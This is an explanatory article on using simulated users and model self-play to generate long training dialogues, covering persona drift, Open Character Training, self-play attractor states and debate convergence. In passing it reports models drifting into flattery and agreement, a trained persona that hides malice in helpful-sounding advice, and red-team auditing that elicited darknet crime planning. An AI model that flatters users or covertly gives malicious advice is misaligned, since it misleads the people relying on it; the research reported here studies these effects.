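# Simulated Users for Generating Long Synthetic Training Dialogues

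## How two models produce a long conversation

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers turn one into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude by training it further to answer people's messages, partly on example conversations. Long conversations with real people are expensive to collect and raise privacy problems, as Luo and Laban point out in *SPASM* (2026), which describes a framework for generating dialogues. Developers can therefore have two models talk to each other. One writes the assistant's replies, and the other, called the user simulator, writes the messages of an invented person, the simulated user. Both can be copies of the same model.

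An assistant trained on such conversations learns to respond to the kinds of messages the simulator writes. Simulators tend to cooperate and pursue the task to its end, and Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, note that they rarely reproduce the frustration or disengagement of real users. The central question about the method is how far this limits what the assistant learns, especially about keeping a stable character over many turns.

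User simulation is older than today's language models. Researchers who built spoken dialogue systems, such as restaurant finders, had few conversations to train them on. Their first simulators, from 1997, were n-gram models, which predict the user's next move from the last few moves. *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2015) describes these and the richer statistical models that followed. In 2007 Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, gave the simulated user a goal and an agenda, and used the simulator to train a dialogue system without any training data. The agenda is a stack of pending moves. For a caller who wants a cheap Italian restaurant and its phone number, the stack would have two moves that state the constraints at the top, then one that asks for the number, then a goodbye.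 At each turn the simulator takes one or more moves off the top, and the system's reply can put new ones on. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) points out that this framework is probabilistic, although many writers call it rule-based. *A Sequence-to-Sequence Model for User Simulation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016) replaced the stack with a neural network that takes in the entire dialogue history. Most of these simulators produced labels for moves, whereas a large language model writes the message itself. Some newer simulators still use agendas, including *ARGUS* (2026). The gap between simulators and humans, which *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) called the major limitation of training against simulated users, also remains a concern.

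### The generation loop

Before the conversation starts, the developer writes a hidden context that describes the user the simulator will play and what that user wants. The simulator uses this context to write the first user message. The assistant receives the message without the hidden context and replies. The program adds both messages to the history and sends it to the simulator, which writes the next user message. The loop repeats until there is a stop signal or the conversation reaches a turn limit. One complete conversation is called a rollout.

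Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, a method for training simulators of people who use a mental health chatbot, write the simulator's step as a formula. Without the subscript for the model's weights, it is:

u_t ~ π(u | h_t, c)

Here u_t is the user's message at turn t, h_t is the history of everything both sides have written up to that point, and c is the hidden context. The simulator π assigns a probability to every possible next message u, given the history and context. The tilde means "drawn at random from", so two runs from the same context usually produce different conversations. The assistant's step is a_t ~ p(a | h_t, u_t), where a_t is the reply and p is the assistant.

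The assistant's formula has no c in it, because much of what the developer wants to train depends on the assistant having to find things out. In the maths conversations of *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), the simulator holds the reference answer and uses it to judge the assistant's work. It may name a wrong step but never hint at the solution. In coding tasks, it holds the full specification of the program and answers only the question the assistant asked. The assistant would have no reason to ask if it could read the specification itself. In writing tasks, the simulator holds the author's notes and gives only the minimum fact needed. To prevent leaks, the simulator returns a structured record, and the program running the conversation forwards only the field with the user's message. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) also stores public messages separately from the simulator's private state.

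*PersonaChatBench* also instructs its simulator to respond to what the assistant wrote rather than work through a fixed list of questions. This is the main advantage of a loop over a questionnaire. If the assistant misreads a request at turn 3, the simulated user can object at turn 4, and the rest of the conversation follows from the mistake.

A developer could also ask one model to write the whole conversation in a single pass. This takes only one call, but both speakers then share a prompt, and nothing prevents each speaker's lines from drawing on the other's information. Luo and Laban prove that the loop can produce any distribution of conversations that the single pass can, provided it uses the same underlying model and gives both speakers identical settings.

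Developers use different methods to end a simulated conversation. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) prompts the simulator to output a fixed termination word once the user has reached the goal or the conversation has come to a natural end. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model on real users' messages and added a special token that the model outputs to end the conversation. Luo and Laban use a separate detector that checks the latest turns for signs of closure, such as thanks or a goodbye, and they cap each speaker at 25 turns. The cap is needed because simulators made by prompting an assistant rarely end a conversation, according to earlier work cited by Naous and colleagues. A simulator that does stop naturally can end the conversation too early for developers who want long dialogues. If the simulated user wants one thing and gets it at turn 4,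 the conversation is over, so a 40-turn dialogue needs a context that gives the user enough to talk about.

### Why the simulator's input swaps the roles

Chat models receive a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled as the user's or the assistant's, and are trained to write the next assistant message. A simulator made from such a model has to write the next user message, so the program swaps the labels in the history before each call to the simulator. It labels the simulated user's earlier messages as the assistant's and the real assistant's replies as the user's, which lets the simulator write its next message in the role it was trained for. A tutorial from LangChain, which makes software for building applications on language models, does the swap in a few lines of code.

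The alternative is to paste the conversation as plain text into one long instruction, with the speaker's name before each turn. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) uses this format for its simulator prompt, so when the simulator writes the user's sixth message, the instruction contains the previous ten messages.

Luo and Laban tested whether labelling the conversation history differently for each model reduces echoing, a failure in which one speaker takes on its partner's language, stance or role. Their program stores each message under a neutral speaker name, then builds a separate copy of the history for each model, with that model's own turns labelled "self" and the other side's labelled "partner". With a standard role-labelled history, human annotators found echoing in between 9% and 82% of the conversations they sampled, depending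 on which two models were talking. The highest rate was for a pair of GPT-4o-mini models. With the relative labels, they found none. The study covered only three model families, all used through commercial services, but such a large difference from changing only the labels is a strong reason to choose them carefully.

An assistant model relabelled as the user can still behave like an assistant. *ToolSandbox* (2024), a test of how well models use software tools, found that the idea of reversed roles confused its user simulator, and that results improved when the prompt described the assistant as another user, "User B". The simulator still sometimes forgot its task and began to act as an assistant. Jeong and colleagues located a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to the user role, and found that activity along it weakens as a simulated conversation goes on.

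### Intent, persona and script

The hidden context can hold three different kinds of instruction, and they control different things.

A user intent is a short statement of what the simulated user wants, for example "get a rental deposit back from a landlord". Naous and colleagues keep intents general. A developer needs an intent to steer the simulator towards a task, but if it contains every detail, the simulator merely repeats the details back. Even a general intent helped their 8-billion-parameter user model predict real users' messages from a collection it had not trained on. The model's perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better, was 14.92 without the intent and 7.42 with it.

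A user persona describes who the simulated user is and how they behave. A tired nurse who types short messages and distrusts long answers will describe a landlord problem differently from a retired lawyer who quotes the lease. Luo and Laban build personas from age, occupation, location, situation, an emotion and its intensity, and habits such as politeness and assertiveness. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* puts the intent and the persona in separate fields of the prompt, and one of its personas is a typical user who makes occasional mistakes and puts in little effort. Separate fields let a developer pair one intent with many personas to get the same request in many voices.

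A script fixes what happens and when. The strictest kind is a list of finished messages that the program sends regardless of how the assistant replies. A looser script sets only the stages (the landlord refuses at turn 10, the user starts to blame the assistant at turn 20) and leaves the wording to the simulator. Scripts let the developer decide when to apply pressure, which matters if the aim is to train an assistant for difficult moments late in a conversation. They also make the simulated user less responsive, since a user scripted to get angry at turn 20 will do so even if the assistant has just solved the problem.

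### Why developers want long dialogues

One reason to train on long dialogues is that people rarely state everything they want at the start. They add details over several turns, and an assistant trained only on single questions has not been trained to combine them.

Developers also want an assistant to keep the same values and manner, its assistant persona, from the first message to the last. Persona drift is gradual movement away from an assigned persona over a conversation. If the training data contains only short exchanges, the assistant's behaviour in late turns depends on whatever carries over from them.

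Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, measured drift in 23 models from 10 organisations. They mainly used one real session between a programmer and the coding agent Claude Code, with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. They took snapshots of the session at 12 positions, gave each model the context from a snapshot, and asked it an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. They then discarded the question and answer so that neither could influence a later measurement. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 3, giving a 3 to an answer that disclaimed personal preferences and a 0 to one that simply named Python as a favourite.

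A long input can degrade a model's answers whatever it contains, so as a control the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length and turn structure. The drift gap is the average score after the filler minus the average score after the real session. On the five questions about coding, 17 of the 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Among models tested at all 12 positions, the gap ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and NVIDIA's Nemotron Super 120B. Simple factual questions, such as 7 times 8, produced no gap in 21 of the 22 models that received them. The real session had therefore changed how the models talked about themselves but not their grasp of simple facts.

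The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. All 23 models received a transcript written by Claude, so most of them were picking up another model's manner. The study did not test each model on its own long sessions. When the researchers moved to 57 sessions with a single newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, the average gap fell to 0.165, and five judge models disagreed on whether it was positive or negative. Newer models also differ widely, with a gap of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and about zero for GPT-6. The scoring also treats any stated preference as a departure from character, so a developer who wanted an assistant with its own tastes would score the same answers differently.

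For anyone generating training dialogues, the timing of the shift may matter more than its size. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already showed a gap of 0.68 after a single agent step, and across the 57 sessions the gap was present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards. Real working material shifted the models about as much when it was shuffled or taken from unrelated sessions, and adding more of it did not shift them further. These results weaken the simplest argument for long dialogues, that an assistant needs many turns of practice because its character weakens with each turn, but they strengthen the argument for realistic ones. Ding and colleagues did not test simulated conversations, so it is unknown whether a simulator's text would shift an assistant as real sessions do or leave it nearly as steady as the filler text did.

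### Training on the result, and what it costs

Developers use the finished conversations in three main ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to assign a higher probability to each assistant reply in the transcripts, given the history before it; developers usually don't train it to predict the user's messages. Preference tuning compares two replies to the same history and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes its own replies during training, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and training updates make high-scoring replies more likely.

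The first two methods can work from stored transcripts. Reinforcement learning on whole conversations needs the loop to run throughout training, because the assistant changes and the simulated user has to respond to its current replies. Each batch therefore requires compute for new rollouts.

The number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the two models process grows faster than the conversation, because each model has to process the whole conversation so far before it can write its next message. Take a dialogue of 40 exchanges, with user messages of 200 tokens and replies of 400. The text comes to 40 × 600 = 24,000 tokens. The assistant processes 200 tokens before its first reply and 23,600 before its fortieth, which covers the 39 earlier exchanges and the new message. Over the dialogue this adds up to 600 × (0 + 1 + … + 39) + 40 × 200 = 476,000 tokens, about twenty times the length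 of the text. The simulator processes another 468,000, plus the hidden context 40 times. Doubling the dialogue to 80 exchanges doubles the text and raises the assistant's total to about 1.9 million tokens, roughly four times as much.

These figures assume that the system keeps nothing between turns. In practice, a server can cache its work on text it has already processed, so at each turn it has to process little more than the new text. The two sides cannot share a cache, though, even when they are copies of one model. The simulator's input opens with the hidden context and carries the opposite labels, so the two inputs differ from the first token.

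## One model playing both sides

The simplest way to simulate a user is self-play, in which copies of the assistant model write both sides of the conversation. The developer needs no second model and no messages from real people. The instructions to each copy vary, and they determine what the assistant practices.

Some developers give both copies of the model the same persona, usually with little guidance about the topic, so neither copy plays a user. Others give the copies different roles, such as supporter and opponent of the death penalty. A developer can also tell one copy to act as a person who wants help and leave the other as the assistant. This third setup is the ordinary generation loop with a role-playing simulator (an assistant model prompted to act as a user), and it is the only one of the three in which the assistant answers something meant to resemble a user's message.

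The method became popular in 2023. In *CAMEL*, Li, Hammoud and colleagues gave two chat agents complementary roles, such as a stock trader and a programmer, and had one instruct the other until they finished a task. Ko and Geiping note in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) that *CAMEL* also documented role-flipping, in which the agents swap roles. The same year, Xu, Guo and colleagues built *Baize* by having ChatGPT write both sides of conversations that began with questions from sites such as Quora and Stack Overflow, then training an open model on the transcripts. For *Self-Directed Synthetic Dialogues* (2024), Lambert, Schoelkopf and colleagues had models talk to themselves while following a plan written beforehand. Each project supplied a task, a person's question or a plan for the conversation. Later experiments supplied none of these and let copies of a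 model talk about any topic.

### Open Character Training

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) used self-play with a shared persona to change a model's character. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI shape their assistants' character in training but do not disclose the full method, and the researchers wanted an open version that others could study. They trained three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) on each of 11 personas, including one that is sarcastic, one that is loving, and one that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice.

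The process starts with a constitution, a handwritten list of about ten first-person statements that describe the character. One statement for the humorous persona is that it is comfortable joking about its own imperfections. The researchers refined the wording after testing early models.

The next step is distillation, which transfers behaviour from one model to another. A larger teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, receives the constitution in its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) and answers a set of prompts in character. The model in training answers the same prompts without the constitution. Preference tuning then favours the teacher's answers over the model's own. Because the training examples leave out the constitution, the model learns to answer in character without being told to. Some of the prompts come from LIMA, an existing collection, and the rest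 are new ones designed to bring out the traits in each constitution.

In the last step, introspection, the distilled model writes more training text itself. This is meant to fill in details of the character that the constitution does not mention. Maiya and colleagues drew on earlier work which found that persona-related traits can pass between models descended from the same pretrained checkpoint, even through text that seems unrelated to those traits.

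Most of the introspection transcripts are self-reflections. The model answers each of ten prompts 1,000 times, which gives 10,000 answers for every pairing of model and persona. For one prompt it writes a long encyclopedia-style biography of itself, and for another it writes a letter to an older version of itself. A Llama model trained to be nonchalant wrote in its biography that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

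The other 2,000 transcripts are self-interactions, which are ten-turn conversations between two copies of the distilled model. Each copy's system prompt contains the constitution and a line explaining that the user is another instance of the same AI. In half the conversations, the prompt gives the copies complete freedom, and in the other half it invites them to reflect on themselves. With the usual label swap, each copy always writes as the assistant. The researchers chose ten turns by trial, because many shorter conversations lacked the creativity they wanted and longer ones were more likely to become too esoteric to understand.

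The last step is supervised fine-tuning on all 12,000 transcripts, about 8 million tokens. The training examples from self-interactions keep a system prompt that tells the model it is talking to a copy of itself. Conversations with ordinary users don't contain that prompt, so whatever the model learns from self-interactions has to carry over to them from conversations explicitly marked as having no human in them.

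### What the training achieved

Maiya and colleagues first tested whether models would keep their persona when told to drop it. They added one of eight such instructions, for example to respond neutrally without adopting any particular style, to each of 500 prompts. A classifier then tried to identify from each answer which of the 11 personas the model was meant to have. Models that got their persona only from a system prompt often reverted to a generic helpful assistant. Activation steering, which sets a persona by adding a vector to the model's internal activity, worked much better in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. The fine-tuned models did best on average, and those trained with both distillation and introspection did better than those trained with distillation alone.

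A second test is closer to the problem of keeping a character over a conversation. The original model, before any character training, answered a prompt, and the trained model then took over and responded to "Tell me more". The generic answer already in the history pulls the trained model back towards generic behaviour. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which combines how often its guesses are right with what share of cases it catches, and is 1 when it makes no mistakes. The last three columns show how often a judge model found the fully trained model's answers more coherent than those of each alternative.

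| Model | F1, distillation only | F1, with introspection | Preferred to distillation only | Preferred to system prompt | Preferred to steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 | 77.0% | 89.2% | 78.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 75.4% | 93.4% | 94.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 | 87.9% | 56.5% | 82.1% |

The gains from introspection are large and appear in all three models. The only coherence result near an even split is Gemma's 56.5% against a system prompt, with a standard error of 6.2 points. The coherence figures should be treated with more caution than the F1 scores because GLM 4.5 Air served as both teacher and judge. Maiya and colleagues warn that model-based grading may introduce bias and circularity. The conversation test ends at the second turn, so it measures recovery from one out-of-character reply but doesn't test whether the character lasts for 20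 or 30 turns.

These results don't show whether the self-interactions were worth generating. The only ablation (a test that removes part of a method to see what it contributes) compares distillation alone with distillation plus all the introspection data. Self-interactions make up a sixth of the introspection transcripts. No run used self-reflections without self-interactions, or the reverse, so the separate contribution of self-interactions is unmeasured. The fully trained models also received about 8 million more tokens of training than the distilled ones, so some of the improvement could come simply from more training on in-character text. The researchers suggest varying the amount, diversity and source of the introspective data in future work, which would help separate these explanations.

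The researchers included the self-interactions because they found the prose drastically more varied than that of the self-reflections. They report that this improved the trained models' writing by reducing model collapse, the loss of variety that can follow when a model trains on model-written text. The paper gives no measurements to support these observations. It is also easy to be more varied than the self-reflections, which are a thousand answers to each of ten prompts. Free conversation can cover a wider range of subjects, as when two sarcastic copies produced an extremely detailed breakdown of watching paint dry.

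### Where free conversations end up

The drift toward the esoteric that made Maiya and colleagues stop at ten turns has a well-known extreme case in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), which describes the model's testing before release. The card reports on 200 conversations of 30 turns between two copies of the model, with minimal prompts such as telling the copies they had complete freedom. In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies quickly began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji (2,725 spiral emoji in one transcript) or blank messages that stood for silence. The word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, on average about 96 times.

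Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor here is a pattern of behaviour that a model reaches late in conversations from many different starting topics. Anthropic had not trained the model to behave this way. In *Claude Finds God*, an Asterisk interview with Anthropic researchers, one of them recalls a "surreal night" of reading transcript after transcript that all moved from consciousness to gratitude to something like bliss.

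Open-ended prompts made the pattern much more common, but it also appeared in conversations with a task. In automated tests where an auditor tried to draw out bad behaviour, Claude Opus 4 entered the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. One began with the model planning a criminal network on the darknet and ended with lines about a "gateless gate".

Later Claude models stopped showing the bliss pattern, but their conversations with themselves still converged. For its Claude Mythos Preview system card (April 2026), Anthropic ran 200 self-interactions of 30 turns with each of several generations of Claude. The bliss pattern appeared in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the 4.5 generation onward. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended 66% of its conversations by exchanging single emoji, and Claude Opus 4.6 ended 57% the same way. With Claude Mythos Preview, 55% of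 conversations ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why the two copies could not end the conversation.

The topics changed as well. Consciousness was the main subject in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of those by Claude Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty, often about its own experience. The end state therefore depends on the model's training, and a developer cannot assume that a new model will behave like the last one. Anthropic also observed that the copies sometimes invented a small task at the start but drifted away from it within a few turns.

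### Why the copies converge

In self-play, each speaker replies to messages from a speaker with the same habits. Suppose the style of a message could be measured on a scale, and each speaker moved its reply a tenth of the way from the previous message's style towards the style it prefers. If both speakers prefer the same style, the remaining distance shrinks by a tenth with every message, so after 20 messages about 12% of it is left (0.9^20). A partner with different preferences would pull the conversation back at every other message. This picture is simplified, but it explains how a habit that is barely noticeable in a single answer can come to dominate a long conversation.

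The process may be stronger than that. Ko and Geiping relay the writer Scott Alexander's proposal that each copy responds with a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tendencies, so the exchange keeps getting warmer. This would fit the course of the Claude Opus 4 conversations, but it has not been tested.

A lack of new material also seems to matter, even without a second copy of the model. Anthropic also tested how Mythos Preview responded to a user who sent only the word "hi", over and over. After about seven turns of confused replies, the model would start some form of entertainment, often a serial story, and escalate it over 50 to 100 turns. Its replies eventually shrank to a single emoji or "hi". The stories differed widely between conversations, but the conversations followed much the same pattern.

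Some of the strangeness also comes from forcing the conversation to continue. When Anthropic let the Claude Opus 4 copies end their conversation at any time, they stopped after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they usually stopped before the spiritual material began. Mythos Preview's circular goodbyes also look like a result of fixing the conversation's length. A fixed number of turns can therefore be enough to fill the second half of a long dialogue with repeated goodbyes.

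### Measuring convergence in debates

Anthropic's experiments used only its own models and mostly gave them no topic. Ko and Geiping tested models from several developers in 20-turn debates on 20 topics, including zoos, the death penalty and school uniforms. In the self-play debates, one copy of a model supported a position and the other opposed it.

To compare how the debates ended, the researchers converted each message into a list of 384 numbers with an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar numbers. They subtracted the average for each topic, so that two messages would not count as alike merely because both were about zoos. The final message of a debate is its endpoint, and the endpoints from all the topics form a cloud for each model. The basin separation score compares this cloud with the nearest cloud belonging to another model:

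S(A) = min over B of d²(A, B) / W(A)

Here d²(A, B) is the average squared distance between an endpoint of model A and an endpoint of model B. W(A) measures the spread of A's endpoints as their average squared distance from their own centre. The table also shows how the spread across topics changed from the first turn to the last. A value below 1 means that conversations on different topics became more alike.

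| Model | Basin separation score | Spread at last turn ÷ spread at first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus (10 turns only) | 1.84 | 2.59 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 1.31 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 1.48 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 1.51 |

The score cannot fall below 1 for any data, so the fact that all eight models score above 1 does not show that each model's cloud is separate from its nearest rival's, as Ko and Geiping take it to. Multiplying out the squares gives d²(A, B) = W(A) + D, where D is the average squared distance from B's endpoints to the centre of A's cloud. The score is therefore 1 + D/W(A), where D is never negative. Two models with identical clouds would each score 2 against the other. Four of the models score less than 2, which happens when the nearest rival has a much tighter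 cloud. The nearest rival for all four is Gemini Flash, which has the tightest cloud of all.

Other checks give better support for the claim that each model has its own way of ending a conversation. When the researchers gave both copies the neutral role of "discussant", the conversations still separated by model, so the debate roles had not created the pattern. When they repeated selected debates with three random seeds, the conversations ended in comparable regions. The endpoints did group by model, but only weakly. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when points lie closer to their own group than to others, was 0.07 for groups based on model and −0.03 for groups based on topic.

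The last column of the table limits the claim further. Conversations on different topics became more similar for only three models (Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5) and less similar for the other five. So for most of these models, an attractor in a debate is a recognisable style that still lets the content vary with the topic, whereas the Claude Opus 4 conversations all ended in nearly the same way. Having something to argue about may explain part of that difference, but the two studies also used different models and measures.

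A judge model scored the messages for traits such as agreement and flattery. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model, scoring 0.33, while Qwen 3.5 was next at 0.12. Anthropic independently found the same habit in Claude Haiku 4.5, where the conversation itself was the main topic in half of the model's unconstrained conversations with itself. Grok stayed the most combative, while Nemotron was forceful and agreed with nearly everything.

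Speakers prompted to take opposite sides moved toward agreement as they debated. Across the debates, including those between different models, agreement rose from 0.28 in the first turns to 0.69 in the last, on a scale from −1 to 1. Rebuttals fell by more than half, and hedging fell from 0.39 to 0.10. These debates would therefore give a developer few training examples of disagreement late in a conversation.

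### Does convergence make the data poor?

When conversations all drift to the same place, their late turns make bad training material. An assistant has little to learn from an exchange of single emoji, and seeing the same ending 200 times teaches it little more than seeing it once. But a developer can stop the conversations before that point, as Maiya and colleagues did, and keep the earlier turns.

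The pull towards a model's own habits might be useful for teaching a character. The introspection data is supposed to sample the character that distillation has already put into the model, and two copies with nothing else to discuss will show a lot of it. Models trained on this data were better at keeping their persona when instructed to drop it, although the self-interaction prompts never asked the copies to challenge each other. Because the ablation is missing, the self-reflections may account for all of this improvement, but the result still counts against the idea that training data must contain attacks to improve resistance to them.

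The stronger objection is that self-play with a shared persona shows a model its own character but few of the things people do to it. Anthropic describes the Claude Opus 4 self-interactions as uniformly warm and enthusiastic. It also screened 250,000 conversations between real users and an early version of the model, and found signs of apparent distress in the assistant's replies in 1,382 of them. The most common cause was repeated requests for harmful or graphic content, and standard refusals seemed to become more agitated when the user persisted. Another common cause was failed technical tasks, often with an increasingly frustrated user. Two copies of a friendly assistant do not pester or blame each other like this, so an assistant trained only on their conversations would get no practice at staying steady when a user does.

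That gap comes more from the instructions than from using one model for both speakers. In a different test for the Claude Opus 4 system card, Anthropic had a Claude-based auditor play 850 simulated users, some ordinary and some abusive or nonsensical. One of them asked the assistant whether it was "completely worthless" at its job and kept insulting it after it apologised. A model that drifts into gratitude when it talks freely to a copy of itself can evidently write a hostile user when told to, though this doesn't show that the user is realistic.

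Open Character Training took its user-like messages mostly from the distillation prompts and added self-play to them, which is much safer than relying on self-play for the whole dataset. Neither Maiya and colleagues nor Ko and Geiping compared an assistant trained on converged self-play with one trained on conversations with varied users, so the size of the harm is unknown. To be useful, that comparison would have to follow the assistants through long conversations under pressure, since the existing robustness tests last only one or two turns.

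### Pairing different models

If convergence comes from two speakers having the same habits, using a different model for the other side should reduce it. Ko and Geiping ran the same debates with 17 such mixed pairs. On average, the distance between the two models' endpoints on a topic was 23.6% smaller than the distance between the endpoints they reached in self-play, so the models became more alike but kept most of their differences.

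Pairs varied widely around the average. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano closed 68.0% of the gap between them, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended up very slightly further apart than in self-play. Some models also moved more than others. Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved along the line from its own self-play endpoint, at 0, to its partner's, at 1. Claude Haiku moved least, 0.27 on average, and most of its partners moved strongly towards it. GPT-4.1 nano moved furthest, at 0.67, but that figure comes from debates with only one partner.

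Mixed pairs added little beyond a mix of the two models' habits and the ordinary variation between topics. On average, the models moved away from the line between their self-play endpoints by 0.82 of its length, but topic variation in self-play would already account for about 0.75. A developer could therefore get most of the apparent novelty from one model by changing the topic.

A mixed pair can also put the partner's habits into the assistant's replies. Models that debated Claude Haiku began to comment on the conversation more than they did in self-play, and partners of GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 became more flattering. If the assistant picks up the simulator's habits, training on its replies would teach it some of the other model's manner, which is a problem when the developer wants it to keep its own character. If the simulator picks up the assistant's habits instead, the simulated user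 starts to sound like the assistant and the dialogues become less varied. A developer would therefore want two models that both resist the other's influence. Even then, the simulator is still a model trained to be an assistant, and Ko and Geiping's mixed pairs grew more agreeable over time, much as copies did. Ko and Geiping did not train a model on any of these debates, so it remains unknown whether an assistant learns more from a mixed pair than from talking to itself.

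## Giving the simulated user a persona

A persona gives the simulated user a life outside the conversation, whereas the speakers in mixed-model debates had only a position to defend. The persona can change which answer is right as well as how the user phrases the request. For example, a user who wants to plan a week of dinners might be a vegan bus driver who works nights and hates being lectured. The assistant has to find out her diet and schedule before it can suggest suitable meals, and it will annoy her if it lectures.

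Developers can give a simulated user a persona in three ways. They can sample attributes such as age and occupation and have a model turn them into a description. They can show the simulator a real person's past writing and tell it to imitate that person. They can also start from a description and add a modelled mental state that changes during the conversation.

### Sampling a person

Luo and Laban's program picks a persona's attributes at random, one value for each of ten fields. The fields are age (18 to 65), occupation (76 options), city (50), situation (44, including a legal problem), emotion (12), intensity of that emotion (three levels), expressiveness, self-disclosure and assertiveness (three levels each), and politeness style (four).

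Randomly drawn values can clash, so a model called the validator checks whether each set is plausible. If it rejects a set, the program draws again. Another model, the crafter, then turns the accepted values into a short description that begins "You are". It also adds a goal that suits the situation, such as getting advice on retirement, so the description contains an intent as well as a persona.

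Before the plausibility check, the fields allow this many combinations:

48 × 76 × 50 × 44 × 12 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 ≈ 31.2 billion

Luo and Laban sampled 500 personas for each of nine pairings of models and generated ten conversations per persona, for a total of 4,500 personas and 45,000 conversations. Each set of 500 covers about one in every 62 million possible combinations.

Coverage is better than that fraction makes it look. If the validator rejects values evenly, 500 personas include each occupation six or seven times and each situation about eleven times. They cover at most 15% of the 3,344 possible pairs of occupation and situation, but the missing pairs matter only if occupation changes how a conversation about the same situation goes, for example if an accountant and a plumber would talk about a divorce differently.

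The bigger problem is that little of the 31 billion comes from differences in behaviour. Age, occupation, city and situation account for about 8 million combinations, and emotion and its intensity multiply that by 36. The four fields that describe how the user behaves have only 108 combinations, and much of that variety may never reach the conversation. In the published algorithm, the simulator receives the crafter's description, and the crafter is instructed to focus on background, not speaking style. The simulator's own prompt mentions the behaviour fields, but in the same words for everyone. Every simulated user is instructed to state their needs clearly, even those assigned low assertiveness, and to write one to three sentences. The dataset's users may therefore vary far more in background than in behaviour.

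Luo and Laban tested whether personas affect the conversation. For each conversation, they embedded all of the simulated user's messages as a single text and found the other conversation with the most similar embedding. When GPT-4o-mini wrote both sides, the closest match had the same persona 96% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini played the user and DeepSeek-V3.2 replied, this fell to 50%. With shuffled persona labels, it was 2%.

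The personas are clearly recognisable, but many can be identified from the subject of the conversation, because all ten conversations with a persona concern the same situation. The test probably used a subset of 50 personas with ten conversations each, since that would produce the 2% baseline, whereas 500 personas would give about 0.2%. With 50 personas spread over 44 situations, a program that recognised only the situation would find the right persona roughly 60% of the time. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether personas change what the simulated user does.

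The same measurements suggest that repeating a persona adds little variety. With GPT-4o-mini on both sides, conversations that shared a persona had an average distance of 0.09, compared with 0.50 for different personas. Luo and Laban reasonably treat tight clusters as a sign that the simulator follows its description, but a developer who wants varied training data would get more from ten personas than from ten runs of one. Changing the responder to DeepSeek raised the distance within a persona to 0.34 and left the distance between personas at 0.50, so the simulated user's messages depended heavily on which model was answering. The responder in this dataset also had instructions to talk like an ordinary person and avoid structured advice, which a developer would have to replace before using the method to train an assistant.

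### A mental state that changes

A fixed description doesn't specify what happens to the user's mood or trust after a bad answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mind2Dialogue*, add a written record of the user's mental state and have a model update it before each message. Each turn has three steps:

s_t ~ π_state(s | p, s_{t−1}, h_t)

u_t ~ π_user(u | p, s_t, h_t)

a_t ~ π_oracle(a | p, s_t, h_t, u_t)

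Here p is the persona and s_t is the mental state at turn t, while h_t, u_t and a_t are again the history, the user's message and the reply. Part of the state changes slowly (values, beliefs, long-term goals) and part changes quickly (mood, immediate worries). The state also includes a log of unresolved goals and of what has raised or lowered the user's trust. The simulator records whether the last reply addressed the user's real concern or only its surface. If the assistant misses the point, the record changes, and the user can be less trusting in the next message.

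In the third formula, unlike the usual loop, the assistant sees the user's hidden mental state, so it can respond to a worry the user has not expressed. Wang and colleagues call this assistant the Oracle. They then fine-tune a smaller student model on the Oracle's replies, removing the mental state from the dialogue examples but keeping the persona. The student is meant to learn to infer the mental state from the conversation.

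This works only when the conversation contains clues to the person's mental state. Wang and colleagues show that the student does best by matching the Oracle's replies averaged over all the mental states that fit its input. Without clues, the student therefore learns to guess the state that is typical for such a person in the training data. Wang and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may express unwarranted confidence about what people think.

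Wang and colleagues use a separate controller to vary the simulated user's behaviour. At each turn, the controller picks one of 14 kinds of move, such as looking up a fact, asking for an explanation or handing over a whole task, or one of two fallbacks. Its prompt ranks diversity above consistency with the persona. Much of the variety in these users' behaviour therefore comes from the controller rather than the persona.

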